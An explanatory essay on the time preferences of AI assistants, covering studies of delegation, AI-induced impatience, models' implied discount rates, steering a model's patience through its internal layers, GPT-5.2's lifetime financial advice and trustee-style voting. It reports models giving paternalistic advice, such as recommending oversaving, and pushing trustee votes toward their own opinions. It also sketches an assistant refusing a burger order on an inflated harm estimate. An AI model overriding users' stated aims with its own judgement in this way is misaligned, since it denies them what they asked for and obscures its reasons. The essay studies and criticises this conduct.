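An assistant also doesn't get a random sample of its user's decisions. In *Entrusting Future to Others' Hands*, Jang and Urminsky (2020) offered people a choice between a chocolate chip cookie and a banana nut muffin, to receive either immediately or in two weeks. They could also leave the decision to a friend, a computer algorithm, the majority or chance. People were more likely to hand over the decision when the snack was for later.

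Jang and Urminsky ruled out some simple explanations. The effect remained when people would learn the result immediately, so they weren't just putting off finding out what they would get. It also remained when they could choose later. They didn't seem to care less about future snacks, since they were no more likely to stick with a default option. But they were less sure what they would want in two weeks, which accounted for about 30% of the effect.

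So Alice may let the assistant choose next week's dinners but order tonight's herself. Suppose she thinks about ten dinners a week ahead and ten on the night, and lets the assistant choose six of the first ten and two of the second. Three-quarters of the choices it makes for her are then advance choices. If its developers measured how happy she was with all eight choices, they would learn a lot about how well it plans and little about how well it handles temptation.

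Someone who delegates a choice isn't necessarily asking for restraint. Many of these people seem to have delegated because they didn't know what they would want later, unlike Schelling's drinker, who hands over his car keys because he does know. Some preferred to leave the choice to chance, which can't protect anyone from temptation. If Alice tells the assistant to pick a dinner for next Thursday, it shouldn't assume that she wants a salad. It could suggest two or three dinners and let her change the order on the day.

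### Waiting for an AI agent

Using an assistant may itself change how patient people are, though we have so far assumed it doesn't. Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Time is shrinking in the eye of AI*, found that dealing with an AI agent instead of a human one made people more impatient. They argue that AI makes people think of fast processing, which makes delays feel longer.

In one experiment described in *Artificial intelligence makes consumers more impatient* (Petrova, 2026), people imagined booking a holiday and waited twenty seconds for advice from either a chatbot or a human travel specialist. Before seeing the advice, they chose between a rebate of $30 immediately and $35 in four weeks. People waiting for the chatbot were more likely to take the $30, and said the four weeks felt further away.

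A small change in how long the wait feels can change such a choice. Suppose someone choosing between $30 now and $35 in four weeks discounts hyperbolically with a k of 0.04 per week. The $35 is worth 35/(1 + 0.04 × 4), or about $30.17, to her now, so she waits for it. If the four weeks feel like five, it is worth only about $29.17, so she takes the $30.

Li and colleagues also found conditions that removed the effect:

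- They told some people that the AI was designed to take extra time over its analysis, so that people no longer associated it with speed.
- The AI replied immediately instead of after fifteen seconds. The proposed explanation is that waiting for a fast machine speeds up a person's internal clock, which can't happen if there is no wait.
- They gave the date of a later rebate, such as October 17, instead of describing it as a month away.

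Delays that feel longer don't always lead to worse decisions. When an AI had selected the car loans on offer, people preferred shorter loans with higher monthly payments, which usually cost less interest in total. Borrowers on LendingTree, a website that uses an algorithm to select loans, also took shorter loans than the industry average. But people who use such a site may be keener to clear their debts, and Li and colleagues accept that the loan data can't establish the cause. The experiments Petrova describes mostly involved imagined purchases and money, and choices about money are a poor guide to how people choose food or work.

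If the effect carries over to everyday decisions, it could widen the gap between Alice's plans and her orders. Suppose every delay feels a quarter longer whenever she uses the assistant. If she discounts at a steady rate and both plans and orders through the assistant, she will be more impatient but still consistent. But if she plans her meals on paper and orders through the assistant, next month's harm will seem further away when she orders than when she planned.

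The remedies are easy to try. The assistant could give dates instead of delays, so that Alice reads "your blood test is on 17 October" rather than "your blood test is in a month". It could also answer her immediately, even when it then holds the order for an hour, as she asked.

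## The time preferences of language models and the advice they give

An assistant that judges what is good for Alice in the long run has to decide how much next year counts compared with tonight. If she hasn't told it, the answer comes from its training. Like a human proxy, it doesn't share her hunger, but it can still favour the present or the future, and it may favour the same one for millions of users.

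Ali Goli and Amandeep Singh reported in 2023 that language models were less patient than people, and Jillian Ross, Yoon Kim and Andrew Lo reported the same in 2024. Newer models have replaced the ones they tested, and most recent results suggest that models are now more patient than people.

### Money now or later, for a user

In *EconEvals*, Fish, Shephard and colleagues (2026) had 16 models choose "for a user" between $100 immediately and a larger sum after one month, six months, one year or five years. They asked each model each question 20 times, reversing the order of the options in half of the trials.

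They summarise the answers as an implied interest rate, the annual rate that best fits all of a model's choices. A lower rate means more patience. If a model chooses $100 now over $106 or less in a year, but waits for $107 or more, its implied rate is between 6% and 7%.

A reliability score measures how well that single rate fits, where 1 is a perfect fit. The one-year questions covered every whole-dollar sum from $101 to $120. Suppose a model never waits for $105 or less, always waits for $110 or more, and waits half the time for the four sums in between. Any single rate will be off by half on each of those four sums, so the model scores 1 − (4 × 0.5)/20 = 0.9.

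The table gives results for eight of the models, none of which is now its company's newest. The last column converts each rate into the sum received five years from now that would be worth as much as $100 today.

| Model | Implied annual rate | Reliability | Equivalent sum in five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3.8% | 0.95 | $121 |
| GPT-5 | 4.9% | 0.98 | $128 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 5.3% | 0.95 | $130 |
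| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.4% | 0.95 | $131 |
| Grok 3 Beta | 5.9% | 0.88 | $134 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 6.8% | 0.91 | $140 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 11.3% | 0.84 | $176 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.4% | 0.80 | $177 |

A model can get a low reliability score because it answered erratically, or because its answers were consistent but didn't fit a single rate. Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored at least 0.89 on each delay taken separately. Its overall score was lower partly because it was especially impatient about waiting one month. In a person, this might look like present bias, though Fish and colleagues point out that it would also be consistent with a fixed cost of switching to the later payment.

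Most of these rates are close to what a saver might earn, so they may reflect the models' financial knowledge rather than patience. The same rates would be wrong for many users. Someone with credit card debt at 20% could use $100 now to save $20 in interest over the year, so a model that chose $107 in a year for her instead would cost her about $13.

When Fish and colleagues stated the user's interest rate in the prompt, all 15 models they tested made the choice that matched it at least 94% of the time, even though the sums were close to the point where the choice should switch. The user's name made almost no difference. Across 36 names and six models, differences between models explained 97.9% of the variation in implied rates, though Gemini 3 Pro Preview gave somewhat different answers for men's and women's names. This is reassuring overall, because a name is a bad reason to change someone's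 advice. But it also means that a user who says nothing about her finances gets a rate that depends on which assistant she uses.

### Why different tests disagree

In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) used a standard questionnaire with 27 choices between a smaller sum now and a larger one later. They estimated k, the steepness of hyperbolic discounting, from the answers, with delays measured in days. A Claude model and a Gemini model both had a k of about 0.0016, compared with 0.013 for a human control group. At those values, $100 in 30 days is worth about $95 now to the models and $72 to the people.

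By this measure the models are much more patient than people, but they look much less patient than the models in *EconEvals*. At Claude 4.5 Opus's rate of 5.3% a year, $100 in a month is worth more than $99 now. The questions differed, and the versions of Claude may have too. The questionnaire's 27 choices also allow only a rough estimate of k.

A second test by Rios-Sialer and colleagues shows how much the method matters. On the questionnaire, Qwen3-4B, a small open model, had a k of 0.0025, about five times as patient as the human controls. When the researchers instead raised or lowered the later sum in each question until the model switched, its average k was 0.076, almost six times the human figure from the questionnaire. When the model also had to write out its reasoning, it never switched on 17 of the 27 questions, even when offered 20 times as much money to wait. It took $31 now over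 $620 in a week, writing that the $31 "provides immediate access to the money".

The researchers also asked the Qwen models to answer as a heroin user. Real heroin patients had a k of 0.025, roughly double that of the controls. But when a larger model, Qwen3-8B, wrote out its reasoning in this role, it chose the later sum on 22 of 27 questions and talked about recovery and better habits. It also chose to wait 117 days for the same $54, saying that the delay "might help with impulse control". If larger models do anything similar, an assistant that tries to imagine what an impulsive user wants may instead imagine what it thinks she ought to want.

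The results from 2023 to 2026 therefore don't show that models are becoming more patient, because the studies used different sums, delays and wording, and some had the model choose for itself while others had it choose for a user. To find a trend, researchers would have to give successive models the same test. *EconEvals* comes close to doing this. In its results, the rate for Anthropic's models fell from 11.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 5.3% for Claude 4.5 Opus, while the rate for Google's rose from 5.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 11.3% for Gemini 3 Pro Preview.

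### Making a model more or less patient

Rios-Sialer and colleagues also looked for the source of these choices inside one small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, each of which passes a list of numbers to the next. The researchers ran the model on two prompts that led to different choices, copied some of the numbers from one run into the other, and checked whether the choice changed. This test and several others pointed to the upper half of the stack, especially one component in layer 24. A simple classifier could tell short-term from long-term text with 99% accuracy using only the numbers in layer 26.

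They could also shift the model's choices by adding a fixed set of numbers to a layer while the model ran. At layer 22, this multiplied the odds of a long-term answer over a short-term one by about 3.4, which would turn an even chance into about 77%. When they tried to shift the choices further, the model's writing got worse.

The same layers also carry unrelated information, such as how reliable a chain of reasoning has been, so they don't control patience alone. But developers may eventually be able to set a model's patience directly instead of leaving it to training, and Rios-Sialer and colleagues think they should. How patient an assistant ought to be with Alice's dinners would still depend on her.

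Users can't change a model's internal numbers, but they can tell it what they want. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) tested whether simple instructions change a model's time preferences. They told 12 models to be either "future-oriented" or "present-oriented", then gave them choices between small sums, such as 19 cents now or 20 cents in four weeks. From each model's answers they calculated a discount factor, which could range from 0.62 to 0.95. If a model followed both instructions fully, its discount factor would therefore differ by 0.33 between them.

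Only two models, DeepSeek-reasoner and grok-3-mini, came close to that. GPT-4o became less patient when told to be future-oriented, and some others, including grok-3, gave the same answer every time. The two that came close were also the only ones that Mazyaki and colleagues classed as reasoning models. The prompt allowed only a single number as an answer, so the other models could not work through the question first, and they might have done better with a freer format.

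The wording of the instruction probably matters too. GPT-4o failed this test, but in *EconEvals* it made the right choice 98% of the time when the prompt stated the user's interest rate. The tasks differed, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests users should be specific. Alice would do better to tell her assistant "no takeaways after nine, except on Saturdays" than to say "help me think long-term".

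### A lifetime of GPT-5.2's advice

Choices between two sums are weak evidence of what happens when someone takes a model's advice year after year. Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026), in *AI Financial Advice*, studied this by combining real people's questions with simulated lives. They asked 1,000 American adults to write three messages to an AI adviser: one describing their finances, one asking how much to spend and save, and one asking how to invest. After removing responses that were too vague or failed an authenticity check, they had 952 sets.

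They then simulated 1,000 people from the age of 22 to 89. Each simulated year has these steps:

- The program picks messages by a survey respondent of similar age, income and employment status, and replaces the respondent's figures with those of the simulated person.
- GPT-5.2 answers in 200 words or fewer.
- A second model turns the answer into dollar amounts for spending, saving and each kind of investment.
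- The program draws that year's pay, job changes and market returns at random, and the results carry over into the next year.

One respondent wanted to go out more without sacrificing savings, and wrote that they "actually struggle to justify spending", which sounds like hyperopia. The program gave this message to a simulated 26-year-old with a take-home income of $62,223. GPT-5.2 recommended putting $300 to $600 a month into a separate "fun" account and spending anything left over on a bigger experience. The second model calculated that someone who followed all the advice would save $17,845 that year, or 29% of their take-home pay. So advice that encourages a frugal person to spend can still involve a lot of saving.

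Much of the advice would help people. In every age group, more than 20% of respondents had less than $10,000 in financial wealth, while almost everyone in the simulation had more than that by age 30. People in the simulation also put nearly all their stock market money into broad funds instead of single companies. GPT-5.2 adjusted its advice to what people told it, recommending a saving rate about 10 percentage points lower when a message mentioned financial hardship.

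To measure the patience implied by the advice, Choukhmane and colleagues estimated the preferences that would lead a perfectly rational person to save and invest as the advice recommends. The best fit had an annual discount factor of 1.034. This factor corresponds to delta, not beta, because it applies equally to every year of delay.

A discount factor above 1 is odd because it means enjoyment counts for more the longer it is delayed. With a factor of 1.034, a person would give up 100 units of enjoyment this year for 97 next year, since 97 × 1.034 is just over 100. Over 40 years this compounds to 1.034^40, or about 3.8, so a pleasure at 65 would count almost four times as much as the same pleasure at 25. The returns on savings don't explain this, because the calculation already includes them.

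The long-run criterion doesn't support such advice either, since it corrects only beta. An adviser with a delta above 1 gives the future more weight than the present, which few planners would want.

One possible reason is that people want to leave money to their children, but respondents rarely mentioned this. Choukhmane and colleagues suggest that the advice may instead be a form of paternalism. If people usually save less than an adviser recommends, the adviser can compensate by recommending too much. Suppose a user should save 14% of her income and most people manage only 70% of any target. A target of 20% would lead most of them to save 14%. But a user with an income of $60,000 who trusted the assistant and followed its advice exactly would save $12,000 a year, without knowing that this was $3,600 more than she should.

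GPT-5.2 may also be repeating popular rules of thumb, without any underlying time preference. Of the saving rates it recommended, 31% were multiples of 10%. In retirement, more than 98% of its recommended withdrawals were 4% of wealth or less, in line with a well-known rule. When simulated people lost their jobs, their income and their recommended spending both fell by about half, although most had savings they could have used. A far-sighted planner would save partly for such times. The 1.034 therefore summarizes the advice, and the model may not have any consistent preference that matches it.

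A more structured prompt lowered the discount factor to 0.990, a normal value, and spending fell less after a job loss. The prompt listed the person's finances and the expected returns, and told the model to act in the client's best interest and draw on training in lifetime financial planning. It also stated that the client didn't care about wealth after death, which removed one reason to save. It is hard to say which of these changes mattered. Extra financial details alone probably weren't enough, because when the researchers added them to people's own messages, the pattern of spending over a lifetime hardly changed.

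Ordinary users don't write prompts like that, and how they write affects how much wealth they end up with. Messages from people who hadn't used AI for financial advice led to 5.7% less wealth at 60 than messages from people who had, mostly because GPT-5.2 told them to save less. Other models' advice was similar to GPT-5.2's. The discount factor was 1.032 for the newer GPT-5.6 Terra and 1.054 for Gemini 3 Flash. Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview was one of the least patient models in *EconEvals*, so even closely related models can rank at opposite ends for patience on different tests.

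### Voting for someone's own good

An assistant's judgement about someone's long-run good depends not only on its patience but also on its predictions of what will happen to them and its view of what would be good for them. *From Delegates to Trustees* (Fulay, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) studies this using a distinction from political theory. A delegate votes as the people they represent would vote, while a trustee votes for what they judge best for those people.

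GPT-4o wrote biographies of 100 imaginary Americans. Four models then voted on a range of policies on behalf of each person. As delegates, the models predicted how the person would vote. As trustees, they scored how well off the person would be after a yes or a no, in both the short term and the long term. The researchers combined these scores into a vote, giving the short and long term different weights. Suppose a model gives yes 40 points in the short term and 70 in the long term, and gives no 60 and 50. The vote is no if only the short term counts and yes if only the long term does. The researchers also asked each model for its own view of every policy, without mentioning a voter.

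On five topics where experts largely agree, such as vaccination and carbon emissions, trustees who emphasised the long term mostly moved closer to the experts. Support for restricting carbon emissions rose from 75% to nearly 100%. But on policies where experts disagree, the votes moved towards the model's own view.

| Model | Delegate votes matching the model's own view | Long-term trustee votes matching it |
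|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 57% | 72% |
| Claude Haiku | 65% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 83% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62% | 73% |

On immigration, for example, average support for admitting more people rose from 59% to 92%. Republican voters' agreement with the models' views on contested policies rose from 19% to 62%, while Democrats' agreement fell from 92% to 86%.

The good result and the bad one may both come from the models' own opinions. On every topic with an expert consensus, the models' default view matched the experts'. A trustee that just followed that view would also have moved towards the experts, so the experiment can't show that thinking about the long term made the votes wiser. A better test would use topics on which a model's default view is wrong.

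The method also treats disagreement as impatience. A voter who opposes a policy on principle isn't giving in to temptation, and will probably still oppose it in 30 years. But the trustee receives only a score, made up by the model, for how well off the voter will be. Giving the long term more weight therefore means relying more on the model's forecasts.

The same thing could happen with Alice's dinner. Suppose a burger gives her 2 units of pleasure and does her 1.5 units of harm, so even her planner would approve. If the assistant has the right beta but overestimates the harm at 3 units, it will refuse to order the burger, and it can still say that it gave her future full weight.

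Because the voters were imaginary, nobody could ask them whether the trustees had served them well. We also don't know whether the delegates predicted their votes correctly, since the voters had never cast any. The experiment is good evidence that these models' judgements about a person's long-run interests shift towards the models' own opinions, but it doesn't show how real people would fare.

### Checking whose aims the advice follows

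A developer could start by varying the user and the model separately to see which affects the advice more. Suppose two people have the same income and savings, but one wants to retire at 50 and the other wants to travel in her thirties. If one model recommends saving 30% to the first person and 28% to the second, and another model recommends 15% and 13%, the advice depends mostly on the model. If both models recommend about 30% to the first person and 14% to the second, it depends mostly on the user.

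A developer can't rely on agreement between models alone, because the models may all have similar time preferences. All three models that Choukhmane and colleagues tested with ordinary prompts had a discount factor above 1. So the developer also needs a standard from the user.

A user's advance plans can help distinguish a correction for present bias from the assistant's own time preferences. Suppose a user saves 8% of her income now, says she wants to save 15% from next year, and is advised to save 25%. When she chose 15%, nothing immediate was at stake, so the first 7 points of the increase could be a correction for present bias. The other 10 points come from the assistant. They may still be good advice if she has overestimated her pension, but then the assistant should be able to tell her that, and she should raise her target once she knows. If she understands the facts and still wants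 to save 15%, the assistant is promoting its own level of patience by recommending 25%.

Some users save too little and others can't bring themselves to spend, so an assistant that followed its users' aims would sometimes tell them to save less. If it nearly always recommends more restraint than they had planned, the bias probably comes from the assistant rather than from its users.

The developer should record users' aims before the assistant starts giving advice, because years of being told to save 25% could change those aims. Choukhmane and colleagues measured what would happen if people followed the advice, but left open whether they would. They cite an early study by Austin Moss, Jackie Wegner and Sarah Zechman, which found that investors do act on the recommendations of an AI investment adviser.

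An assistant could also be more open about the assumptions behind its advice. If it recommends 20% because most people fall short of their targets, it could say that 14% would be enough for someone who sticks to it. It could tell Alice how much harm it thinks a weekly burger would do and how sure it is, so that she or her doctor can correct the estimate before she bases a rule on it.
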